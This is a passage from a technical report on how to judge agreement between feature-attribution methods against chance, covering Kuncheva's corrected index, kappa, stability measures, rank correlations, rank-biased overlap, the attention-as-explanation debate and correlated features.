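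They also don't report the lengths of the texts, so we can only estimate the chance level from assumed lengths. For two lists of 20, it would be 0.113 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.035 in one of 300. Average agreement in the five categories ranged from 0.171 to 0.335, so the methods probably agreed more than random lists would.

The paper's main conclusion, that agreement rises with predictive performance, is harder to support. The model correctly identified 86% of cancer abstracts but only 6% of those on general pathological conditions, and these categories had the highest and lowest agreement, respectively. But each agreement figure comes from a single abstract. If the cancer abstract had 100 tokens and the other had 300, their chance levels would differ by 0.078, nearly half of the observed gap in agreement.

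Of the paper's 50 Jaccard values, 43 could not have come from comparing two sets of exactly 20 tokens. Two such sets can share 0 to 20 tokens, which allows only 21 possible values. The highest published value, 0.529, is 9/17, which would mean 17 different tokens across both sets, but two sets of 20 must contain at least 20. The most likely explanation is that repeated words were merged before the comparison. The lists would then be shorter than 20, by different amounts for different pairs, and the chance levels above would be too high.

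*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines k as a percentage of the features instead. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data or which units dropout randomly switched off during training. They then measured feature agreement between the attributions of networks that performed about equally well and predicted the same class, setting k to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features.

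Setting k as a percentage of the features keeps the chance level the same across datasets. For the top 10%, it is about 0.10 whether a dataset has 21 features or 3,072. The scores changed with k, as expected, but the comparison between sources of randomness was broadly stable. Changing the starting weights generally lowered agreement more than changing the data order or dropout did, and the order of conditions changed mainly where their scores were close. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of k.

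They suggest that incidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, because the top 10% there covers about 307 components rather than a handful. This needs correcting, because two random lists are still expected to share 10% of their components. With longer lists, it is almost certain that they share at least one component, but the proportion they share varies less. The standard deviation of feature agreement between random lists is 0.20 for two features out of 21 and 0.016 for 307 out of 3,072.

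### Kuncheva's correction

A percentage makes chance levels equal but doesn't remove them, and it is no help in comparing results that already exist for different values of k and n. The usual remedy dates from 2007. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, was studying algorithms that choose which features a classifier should use. These often return different features when the training data are split differently, and she wanted to measure how consistent the choices were. She asked for three properties:

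- For given n and k, the index should rise with the number of shared features.
- Its limits should be constants that don't depend on n or k, and it should reach its maximum when the sets are identical.
- It should have a constant value for sets drawn independently at random.

Raw feature agreement fails the last requirement, because its value for random sets is k/n. Kuncheva's solution was to measure how much of the available distance above chance the two sets cover:

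corrected score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected).

If two sets of k features share r of them, the observed overlap is r, the expected overlap is k²/n and the maximum is k. Multiplying the top and bottom by n gives

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

Her example uses two rankings of ten features: 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6 and 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5. At k = 3 they share two features, 7 and 9, so the score is (20 − 9)/(3 × 7) = 11/21 = 0.524. Extending the calculation to every k gives the following.

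| k | Shared | Raw feature agreement | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

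From k = 5 onwards, the raw score keeps rising while the corrected score falls. At k = 9, the two lists share eight of their nine features, which is slightly worse than chance. At k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is already complete, so the formula divides zero by zero. Kuncheva suggests setting the score to 0 in this case for completeness, but in a study of short texts it is better to leave such inputs out and report how many there were.

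The corrected score still varies with k, because the correction removes only the variation that list length alone produces. The remaining variation may be real, for example if two methods agree on the top features but not on the rest. It may also be noise, as the jump from 0.17 to 0.60 probably is with only ten features. A researcher who picks k after seeing such a table can choose one that gives a favorable score, so it is safer to fix k in advance or report the score at every k.

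Kuncheva also generated ten random rankings and averaged three indices over all pairs. Her own index stayed near zero at every k, while the Jaccard index rose with k. The third index, a similarity based on Hamming distance, counts the features that are in both sets or in neither. It was high for small and large k and low in between. With ten features, its expected value is 0.82 at k = 1, 0.50 at k = 5 and 0.82 at k = 9, so an analyst using it could make random choices look consistent by selecting very few features.

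For a COMPAS defendant with n = 7 and k = 5, two lists that share four features have a raw agreement of 0.80 and a corrected score of (28 − 25)/(5 × 2) = 0.30. The corrected score is −0.40 if they share three features and 1 if they share all five. These three scores average zero when weighted by their probabilities under random selection (10/21, 10/21 and 1/21).

Kuncheva's lower bound of −1 applies to every n and k, but two lists reach it only if each covers exactly half the pool and they share nothing. The lowest possible score is −k/(n − k) for lists shorter than half the pool and −(n − k)/k for longer ones. Two lists of ten attention heads from a pool of 512 can't score below −0.02, so a score of −0.02 there means no overlap, while on COMPAS it would be an ordinary chance result.

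A corrected score for a single input can still be imprecise. Under random selection with n features, its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), whatever k is. That is 0.41 for seven features, 0.15 for 44 and 0.04 for 512. A score of 0.30 for one COMPAS defendant, described by seven features, is therefore less than one standard deviation above zero.

### Kappa, correlation and the corrected Jaccard index

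The same number turns up under other names. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance when they sort items into categories. Here the methods are the raters, the units are the items, and the categories are "selected" and "not selected". In the COMPAS example both methods select four features, both leave out one, and they differ on two, so they treat 5/7 of the features alike. If each selected 5/7 of the features independently, they would treat (5/7)² + (2/7)² = 29/49 alike. Kappa is then

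(35/49 − 29/49) / (1 − 29/49) = 6/20 = 0.30.

For two sets of equal size, kappa equals Kuncheva's score. So does the Pearson correlation between the two selections when each is written as a row of ones and zeros. Its numerator is r/n − k²/n² and its denominator is (k/n)(1 − k/n), which simplifies to the same formula. Papers that report kappa, this correlation or Kuncheva's index can therefore be compared directly, as long as the two sets in each pair are the same size. When the sizes differ, kappa and the correlation give different values, which matters for circuits.

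The corrected Jaccard index differs from the other two corrected indices even for equal sizes. In the same example, the observed Jaccard index is 0.667 and its expected value is 0.569, so the corrected value is (0.667 − 0.569)/(1 − 0.569) = 0.23. Feature agreement and the share of features treated alike both have a corrected value of 0.30 because they rise by a constant amount for each additional shared feature, and all indices with that property have the same corrected value. The Jaccard index rises by more with each additional shared feature, so it gives partial overlap a lower score relative to perfect agreement. Both 0.30 and 0.23 are correct, but readers can't tell which one a paper means by "chance-corrected agreement" unless it names the index.

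### Many lists, and lists of different sizes

Kuncheva's formula compares two sets of the same size. For more than two sets, she averaged the score over all pairs. Lists of different sizes are common in interpretability because dynamic k and circuit discovery both produce them. Comparing them requires a more general measure.

Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, found that the simple correlation coefficient had all the properties they considered necessary. Brown's web page for *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* now describes its results as superseded by a longer article. In that article, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties:

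1. The measure is defined for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It falls strictly as the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
3. Its bounds don't depend on the number of features in the pool or in the sets.
4. It reaches its maximum if all the sets are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value is constant when the sets are random.

None of the 15 published measures they checked had all five properties. The Jaccard index lacks only the correction for chance, and Kuncheva's index lacks only the ability to handle varying sizes.

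Their own measure starts from individual features. Suppose there are M sets, and let p be the proportion of them that include a given feature. A feature that every set includes, or that none does, adds no disagreement. One that half the sets include adds the most. The variance of a feature's selection, s² = (M/(M − 1)) p(1 − p), captures this. With k̄ for the average set size, the measure is

Φ = 1 − (average of s² over all n features) / ((k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)).

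The denominator is the average variance expected from random sets. Suppose three methods select words {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6, 7} from a text of ten words. Words 1 and 2 are on every list and words 8 to 10 are on none, so their variance is zero. Each of the other five is on one or two lists, so its variance is s² = 1.5 × (1/3) × (2/3) = 1/3. The average variance over all ten words is 0.167 and the average set size is 4, so Φ = 1 − 0.167/(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.31.

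When all sets have the same size, Φ equals Kuncheva's average over pairs. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from the kappa literature, on which values below 0.40 are poor, values from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and higher values are excellent. By this standard, four shared features out of five on COMPAS would count as poor agreement. However, the cut-offs are conventions from studies of human raters.

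When the sets differ in size, Φ is only approximately zero on average under random selection. If two methods select 4 and 8 words at random from 20, they share 1.6 words on average, and Φ averages −0.05. The discrepancy shrinks as sets are added or their sizes become more similar, so it matters mainly for pairs. Cohen's kappa averages exactly zero in this situation.

The link to Fleiss' kappa also lets us compute confidence intervals and test whether two procedures are equally stable. In simulations by Nogueira and colleagues with 100 sets and 100 features, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.8% to 94.3% of 10,000 repetitions.

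These intervals assume that the sets are independent samples from one random process. That assumption suits circuit discovery or feature selection repeated on resampled data, but not five attribution methods that a researcher picked by hand, since those weren't sampled from a population of methods. To compare two fixed methods over many texts, it makes more sense to compute a corrected score for each text using its own n and k, then average the scores and base the interval on how they vary between texts.

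### Difference, ratio or corrected score

The excess over chance can also be reported as a difference (observed minus expected) or a ratio (observed divided by expected). The three summaries can give very different impressions of the same data. Every row of the table uses feature agreement. The news row is calculated as if every sentence had the average length of 44 words, and the last two rows are for lists of ten attention heads.

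| Comparison | Observed | Chance | Difference | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4 of 5 shared | 0.80 | 0.714 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS, 5 of 5 shared | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| News, gradient and gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.250 | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 512 heads, 1 of 10 shared | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 5.1 | 0.08 |
| 512 heads, 5 of 10 shared | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.48 | 26 | 0.49 |

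The ratio can't exceed n/k. On COMPAS even identical lists reach only 1.4, while a single shared head out of ten gives 5.1. Ratios are useful for showing how unusual an overlap is within one sparse setting, but they make agreement look strong in large pools and weak in small ones. The difference is easier to explain because it keeps the units of the original score: the two COMPAS lists share 0.43 more features than random lists would. But its ceiling, 1 − k/n, also depends on the setting.

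Only the corrected score gives chance agreement and perfect agreement the same values for every dataset and k, so it is the best of the three for comparisons across them. In sparse settings it hardly differs from the raw score, and the correction matters much less than the choice of null model. Whichever summary a paper uses, it should also report the observed agreement, n and k so that readers can calculate the other two summaries.

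### Whether chance is the right yardstick

Some statisticians reject the correction altogether. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) studied how much US immigration judges agree on asylum applications, and decided against using kappa. Two judges would decide independently only if the cases had no common features that influenced their decisions. That is unlikely, so Auerbach and Sobel see no clear reason to compare actual agreement with the agreement expected under independence. They also point out that kappa can rank pairs of raters differently from raw agreement.

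The case for raw agreement is strongest when the agreement itself has consequences. Two judges who each grant 90% of applications, entirely at random, would agree on 82% of cases. Kappa would be zero, yet most applicants would have got the same answer from either judge. A bank that tells rejected applicants the top five reasons for its decision might want to know how many of those reasons would change if it replaced LIME with SHAP. Raw agreement measures this, and the bank doesn't need to compare it with the agreement between random lists.

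The case is much weaker when agreement serves as evidence that two methods have found something real about a model. The comparison with chance then shows what score the methods could have reached without any information about the model, and this doesn't require independence to be plausible. The margins also come from different sources. The rate at which a judge grants asylum is part of the judge's conduct, whereas the analyst chooses a fixed k, so the agreement it creates isn't evidence about either method. Methods that determine their own list lengths are closer to the judges, because the number of units they select is part of the result.

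When n and k are the same, the corrected score increases with raw agreement, so correction can't change the order of method pairs within one heatmap. It can change the order of results from settings with different n or k. Four shared features out of five on COMPAS give a raw agreement of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the news sentences, but the corrected scores are 0.30 for COMPAS and 0.48 for the news sentences. The corrected order is more informative about which result is better evidence of agreement between the methods.

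The objection to independence exposes a limit of the size-matched null. If two methods favour the same words regardless of what the model is doing, their corrected score will still be above zero. Removing that overlap requires a stricter null model.

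## Judging rank correlations over whole lists

Rank correlation does not require a choice of k, and its chance level is zero for any number of units. But the correlation between two random orderings is rarely exactly zero, and its typical distance from zero depends on the number of units. Most units in a long text or a large image also have scores at or near zero, and these units can push the correlation towards 0 or towards 1 regardless of how well the two methods agree on the units that matter.

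### How far random orderings stray from zero

For two independent orderings of n units without ties, Spearman's rho has variance 1/(n − 1) and Kendall's tau has variance 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)).

| Units n | Standard deviation of rho | Standard deviation of tau |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.021 |

A rho of 0.40 for one COMPAS defendant, with seven features, is about one standard deviation above zero, so random orderings would often score that high. The same rho for a text of 1,000 tokens would be more than 12 standard deviations above zero.

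Tau has a smaller spread than rho under random ordering, so their raw values are not directly comparable. The ten-unit lists at the start of the report had a rho of 0.73 and a tau of 0.56. Each is 2.2 of its own standard deviations above zero, so the two measures give equally strong evidence against random ordering.

With many units, even trivial agreement is statistically significant. A tau of 0.06 over 1,000 units is nearly three standard deviations above zero, but it means only that the methods order 53% of pairs the same way, compared with an expected 50% for random orderings.

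Very short lists have the opposite problem. *XU-RS* (2026), on explanations of uncertainty in language models, checks the stability of a ranking of only six prompt sections: the question, four answer options and the "Answer:" prefix. The check requires a median rho of at least 0.90 over 20 questions. With six sections, only the identical ordering and the five that swap two neighbours reach 0.90, so a random ordering reaches it with probability 6/720, or one in 120. A median that high would be strong evidence against random ordering. However, each section's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so long sections will tend to rank above short ones in every run, and part of the agreement may come from section length.

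### When the top agrees and the rest is noise

Suppose that two methods score 1,000 units. They put the same ten units first, in the same order, and order the other 990 at random. The top ten add nothing to the sum of squared rank differences. The other 990 units share the same 990 ranks in both lists, and their squared differences add up to 990(990² − 1)/6 on average. The expected correlation is therefore

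ρ = 1 − 990(990² − 1)/(1,000(1,000² − 1)) = 0.030.

That is less than one standard deviation (0.032) above zero. Tau's expected value, 0.020, is also less than one standard deviation (0.021) above zero. Yet the chance that two random orderings have the same first ten units in the same order is about one in 10³⁰.

Kendall's tau gives every pair of units equal weight. In a list of 1,000 units, only 9,945 of the 499,500 pairs, or 2%, include a top-ten unit. The other 98% compare units that neither method ranks as important, and in a real text their order may depend on tiny differences in score or on sampling noise. Two methods can therefore agree perfectly on the units a reader would look at and still have a correlation near zero over a long list.

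### Ties and shared zeros

Sparse scores can also have the opposite effect. Suppose two methods score 100 units and give non-zero scores to the same ten. The other 90 tie at zero, and the usual treatment gives each of them rank 55.5, the average of ranks 11 to 100. With ties, the shortcut formula for rho, which uses squared rank differences, is no longer exact, so the analyst has to compute the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks.

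If the two methods order the ten non-zero units in exactly opposite ways, rho is still 0.993. A random order gives 0.996 on average, and an identical order gives 1. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the gap between the ten units and the 90 zeros.

In sparse settings, rho in effect measures set overlap. If each method gives non-zero scores to ten units out of 100 and the two sets share five units, Kuncheva's corrected score is 0.444, and rho averages 0.443 when the order within the sets is random.

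The value of Kendall's tau depends on which version the analyst uses. Corsi and Urbano explain that τ-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties at random, while τ-b adjusts for the information lost to ties. A pair of units tied in both lists drops out of τ-b. For the ten reversed units and 90 zeros, τ-a is 0.17 and τ-b is 0.90. If a paper reports only "Kendall's tau" on sparse scores, readers can't tell which version it used.

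Whether a rho of 0.99 is impressive depends on where the zeros came from. If both methods could have given any of the 100 units a non-zero score, it is remarkable that they gave one to the same ten, since two random sets of ten would match about once in 17 trillion tries. Under a null model that shuffles all 100 scores, rho still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(n − 1), even with ties.

The input often determines which features get a score of zero. Programs pad short texts with empty tokens to make all inputs the same length, and an analyst may forget to remove them. On images with black backgrounds, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which is zero. Integrated Gradients does the same if its baseline is a black image. The two methods then share thousands of zeros, whatever the model has learned.

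The table shows the average correlation between two methods when tokens are ranked by absolute score. Each method puts the 20 real tokens in random order and gives every padding token a score of zero.

| Padding tokens | Rho | τ-b | τ-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 44 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 108 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

Ten padding tokens that both methods score as zero can raise rho from 0 to 0.69. The inflation is smaller when the ranking keeps the signs of the scores, because the zeros then fall between the positive and negative scores. It disappears on average if positive and negative scores are equally common. It is safer to drop units that could not have received a non-zero score and to report how many remain.

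Breaking ties by position in the input is worse than averaging the ranks. Two methods that gave every token a score of zero would then produce identical rankings and a rho of 1. Corsi and Urbano found this kind of inflation in search-engine rankings when software broke ties by document ID, which put tied documents in the same order in both lists. (Ties also matter when researchers select the top attention heads for a circuit.)

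### Rank-biased overlap and its chance level

A measure that gives the top ranks more weight avoids much of this trouble. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced one such measure, rank-biased overlap, to compare search engine results. It is based on a simple model of a user who reads down a list and, after each item, continues with probability p, called the persistence. The user reads 1/(1 − p) items on average, or 10 when p = 0.9. Rank-biased overlap is the average feature agreement at the depth where the user stops.

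At p = 0.9, the two methods that agree on the top ten of 1,000 units have a rank-biased overlap of about 0.86, although their rho is only 0.03. The overlap also varies with how the two methods order the ten non-zero units. If matching groups of zeros count as full agreement, it is 0.51 when the two orders are opposite, 0.65 on average when they are random, and 1 when they are identical.

Unlike rho and tau, rank-biased overlap has a chance level above zero. Two random orderings of n units share a fraction d/n of their first d units on average, so the expected score is the average reading depth divided by n, with the depth capped at the length of the list. For lists cut off at length k, this gives

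(1 − p^k) / (n(1 − p)),

assuming that the agreement at depth k continues below it, as the usual point estimate does. For complete lists, k = n.

| Units n | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

*Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* (Dragnev, 2024) estimated these levels by simulation because the measure lacked a reference value. For a pool of 1,000 items and p = 0.99, the average rank-biased overlap rose from 0.0095 for lists of 10 to 0.063 for lists of 100 and 0.097 for lists of 350. The formula reproduces all 21 averages in Dragnev's table to within 1.5%.

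In the earlier ten-unit example, most of the increase in rank-biased overlap with p came from the chance level. The overlap was 0.30, 0.59 and 0.76 for p = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, while the chance levels are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.65, which gives chance-corrected scores of 0.13, 0.26 and 0.30. Without the correction, agreement appears to improve much more further down the list. Two random rankings of a COMPAS defendant's seven features score 0.75 on average at p = 0.9, so the measure is a poor choice for seven features unless the analyst corrects it for chance or uses a small p.

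The correction hardly matters in large pools. With 100,000 documents, for example, the chance level of rank-biased overlap at p = 0.9 would be 0.0001. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that score training documents for their influence on a language model's output. It computes rho, tau and rank-biased overlap for each test example, then averages them. In a pool that large, the three measures would differ mainly in which part of the list they reflect, so a low rho alongside a high rank-biased overlap would suggest agreement near the top and noise below. The paper also tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

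### The debate over attention as explanation

Rank correlation was central to a well-known dispute about attention weights. Text classifiers of the late 2010s typically used a recurrent network to process the text and gave each word a weight, and the prediction depended on the weighted average. Researchers often displayed these weights as heatmaps to explain what the model had relied on.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explained predictions, it should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained recurrent models on classification, question answering and inference tasks. For each text, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each of two sets of scores, one from the gradient and the other from the change in output when each word was left out.

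The table gives some of Jain and Wallace's results for the gradient. For datasets with two classes, it shows results for the class coded 0. Jain and Wallace did not report the values in the chance column, which follow from the formula for tau and the average length of the texts.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean tau | Standard deviation under chance | Share of texts with significant tau |
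|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 59% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 31% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 100% |
| CNN (news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.47 | 0.015 | 100% |

Jain and Wallace called the correlations modest. They gave no chance range, though their significance tests serve a similar purpose. They point out that the share of significant results depends largely on text length. For example, the CNN articles had half the mean tau of the SST sentences but many more significant results.

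A tau of 0.47 over 1,858 tokens is about 30 standard deviations above chance and means that attention and the gradient put nearly three quarters of token pairs in the same order, so the two are related. Jain and Wallace argued that the agreement is too weak for an explanation. Testing that claim requires a comparison with the agreement that good explanations would show, which a chance baseline doesn't provide.

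Gradient and leave-one-out scores generally correlated with each other much better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the mean tau between attention and gradient was between 0.48 and 0.84, but some of that correlation is built in, which weakens the comparison. Each word's effect on that model's output is its attention weight multiplied by a quantity that depends only on that word, so the gradient contains the attention weight as a factor.

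Jain and Wallace used both comparisons to answer the objection that irrelevant words add noise to tau. They argued that noise should have lowered those correlations too, but it didn't. They still accepted that noise might contribute, that attention might agree strongly with the other scores on the top k words alone, and that how strong the correlation "should" be is subjective.

They also found, without using rank correlation, that shuffling a model's attention weights often barely changed its prediction, and that they could often construct very different weights that gave almost the same output.

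*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied mostly to these other experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately from the rest of the model and had given no baseline for how much attention normally varies. To get a baseline, they retrained the model with eight random seeds. Attention was surprisingly stable across seeds on SST, but it already varied considerably on the negative class of the diabetes data, which made the constructed alternatives there less striking.

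They also trained models whose attention weights were all equal. On 20 Newsgroups, which had the lowest tau in the table, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.942 with learned attention and 0.934 with equal weights. If a model hardly depends on learned attention, a low correlation in that model is poor evidence about attention in models that depend on it more.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes data, the simpler model's F1 score was 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The attention weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, despite their moderate correlation with the gradient.

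Another objection is that established attribution methods might fail the same test. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP with attention, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. They applied the methods to DistilBERT, a transformer, and to a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's. The averages for the established methods exclude pairs in which one method is a version of the other.

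| Model | Mean tau among established methods | Mean tau between them and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.17 |

On the recurrent model, attention agreed less with the other methods than they did with one another, as Jain and Wallace had found. On DistilBERT, the established methods agreed with attention slightly more than with one another, so rejecting attention there because of its low tau would mean rejecting them as well.

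The longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), adds standard deviations but still no chance range. For LIME and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT, the mean tau on SST-2, another version of the film review sentences, was 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Random orderings of 19 words have a standard deviation of about 0.17 too, so the result for a single sentence usually can't be told apart from chance. The mean is more precise. With 500 sentences its standard error is about 0.008, so a small amount of real agreement remains. For the same two methods on pairs of questions from Quora, the mean was 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. (Averaging over many inputs raises questions of its own about independence.)

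Neely and colleagues also give an example sentence in which almost every method highlighted the word "technically", though the average tau between methods was only 0.01. One example can't establish how common this is, but it matches the calculation for 1,000 units. Low tau is good evidence that two methods don't produce interchangeable rankings. It doesn't show that they disagree about the most important words, and researchers can't use it to identify which method is wrong. Neely and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, partly because several different rankings might describe the same prediction equally well.

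### Later work on attention

The result also depends on how researchers turn attention into one score per word. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, and Neely and colleagues combined them with attention rollout. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open language models can help explain closed ones, compares three ways of combining attention. The average and the maximum over heads had an r² (the squared Pearson correlation) of 0.67 to 0.96 with each other, but rollout had at most 0.054 with either. Because a squared correlation can't be negative, its chance level is 1/(n − 1) rather than zero, which is 0.053 for a text of 20 tokens. The low tau for DistilBERT may therefore partly reflect the choice of rollout.

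The choice of similarity measure can be just as misleading. In *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021), attention and importance scores for most of 10,000 test images had a tau of only 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each list's average, so it is above zero for any two lists of positive numbers and can be high even when the lists are unrelated. Two long lists of independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The low tau and high cosine similarity are therefore consistent, and the high cosine similarity alone doesn't show agreement.

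Some recent work tests attention by changing the input instead of comparing rankings. *ICE* (2026) scores explanations by a win rate and labels values between 50% and 55% "near-random". On an inference dataset, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86% when the test deleted words, but 43% when it replaced them with retrieved text. For a Qwen model, the rate was about 77% in both cases. Whether attention looks faithful therefore depends on the model and the test, and these direct tests also have baseline problems.

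Neither Jain and Wallace nor Neely and colleagues compared their correlations with a null model stricter than random ordering. *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (2015) shows how much difference a stricter model can make. It measures agreement at each depth of several lists and compares it with two chance ranges, each from 400 permutations of a gene expression dataset. The first range uses randomly ordered lists, and the second uses lists produced by rerunning four ranking methods on data shuffled to remove the real associations. Agreement was closer in the second case, because the methods tended to pick similar genes even when the data contained only spurious associations. Agreement on the real data was closer than in either case.

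## Allowing for correlated features and favoured positions

The size-matched null treats units as interchangeable, but in real inputs they rarely are. Methods tend to select neighbouring pixels or correlated columns together, which makes large overlaps more common by chance. Two methods can also select different near-duplicates of the same feature, which makes real agreement look weaker. Some positions get high scores in almost every input, which raises the chance level of agreement.

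### Features selected together

Suppose 100 features fall into 20 blocks of five, and the features in a block are so closely correlated that a method selects all of them or none. Two methods each pick two blocks at random, which gives each a list of ten features. Every feature has a one-in-ten chance of being on a given list, so the mean overlap is 1, the same as if each method had picked ten features individually at random, but the overlap can only be 0, 5 or 10.

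| Shared features | Probability, ten separate features | Probability, two blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.330 | 0.805 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.669 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 0.0007 | 0.195 |

Random selection of blocks produces an overlap of five features almost one time in five. An analyst who used the size-matched null would put the probability of that overlap at about one in 1,500.

The standard deviation of Kuncheva's corrected score now depends on the number of blocks rather than the number of features, which raises it from 1/√99 = 0.10 to 1/√19 = 0.23. The chance level of feature agreement stays at 0.10, but the expected Jaccard index rises from 0.055 to 0.068, because the index gives extra weight to large overlaps.

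This happens only if both methods select in blocks, such as whole phrases or patches, because the hypergeometric formula holds as long as one of the two lists is a random draw of separate features. It matters more for a single input than for an average over many, because clustering doesn't shift the average feature agreement of random lists, and a confidence interval based on how scores vary between independent inputs already includes the extra spread.

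### Duplicates that hide agreement

Correlation can also make two methods look less consistent than they are. Suppose a model has 20 input features, and five pairs of duplicates among them carry all the signal. Two methods find all five signals, but each picks one member of every pair at random. They choose the same member half the time, so on average they share 2.5 of their five features. Their average feature agreement is therefore 0.50, compared with a chance level of 0.25, which gives a corrected score of only 0.33. They share one feature or none in six cases out of 32.

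A method may also split credit between duplicate features. If it splits a signal worth 0.30 into two scores of 0.15, both duplicates rank below an unrelated feature with a score of 0.20 and may drop out of the top k.

Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, found that existing stability measures systematically underestimate stability when features are redundant. Hamer and Dupont (2021), in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, showed that they can also overestimate it. They simulated data with five groups of highly correlated, relevant features and 1,000 weakly relevant others, then ran feature selection on 30 resampled versions. The group lasso selected either all of a group or none of it, so Φ, the stability measure from Nogueira and colleagues, rose as the groups grew. The ordinary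 lasso usually picks one or a few arbitrary members of a group, so Φ fell. In both cases, the selected features carried much the same information throughout.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an algorithm finds all five groups in every run and adds 35 of the other 1,000 features at random. With one feature per group, Φ is 0.12. With ten features per group, Φ is 0.57 if the algorithm selects whole groups and 0.01 if it selects one random member of each.

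### Grouping features before the comparison

The simplest remedy is to group correlated features and compare the groups. The 20 features in the duplicate example become 15 groups. Both lists contain the same five groups, so agreement is 1, compared with a chance level of 5/15 = 0.33. In the block example, the methods share zero, one or two of 20 blocks, and the hypergeometric formula is valid again.

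The analyst should define the groups without looking at the attributions, for example by clustering columns by their correlation in the training data, joining the pieces of a word, or dividing an image into regions.

Groups of unequal size complicate the null model. Suppose that 20 features form one group of ten and ten groups of one, and that two methods each pick a single feature at random. Both picks fall in the large group with probability 0.25 and on the same feature outside it with probability 0.025, so the methods agree on the group 27.5% of the time. A null model that treated the 11 groups as equally likely would give 9%. A better null model draws random features and then converts them to groups. Even this isn't enough if a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, because large groups will then tend to rank high for every method.

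### Measures that credit similar features

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about every feature, but correlation doesn't always divide features into clear groups. Feature A may be very similar to B, and B to C, even though the similarity between A and C is below the threshold for grouping. Similarity-aware measures avoid this problem by comparing features in pairs.

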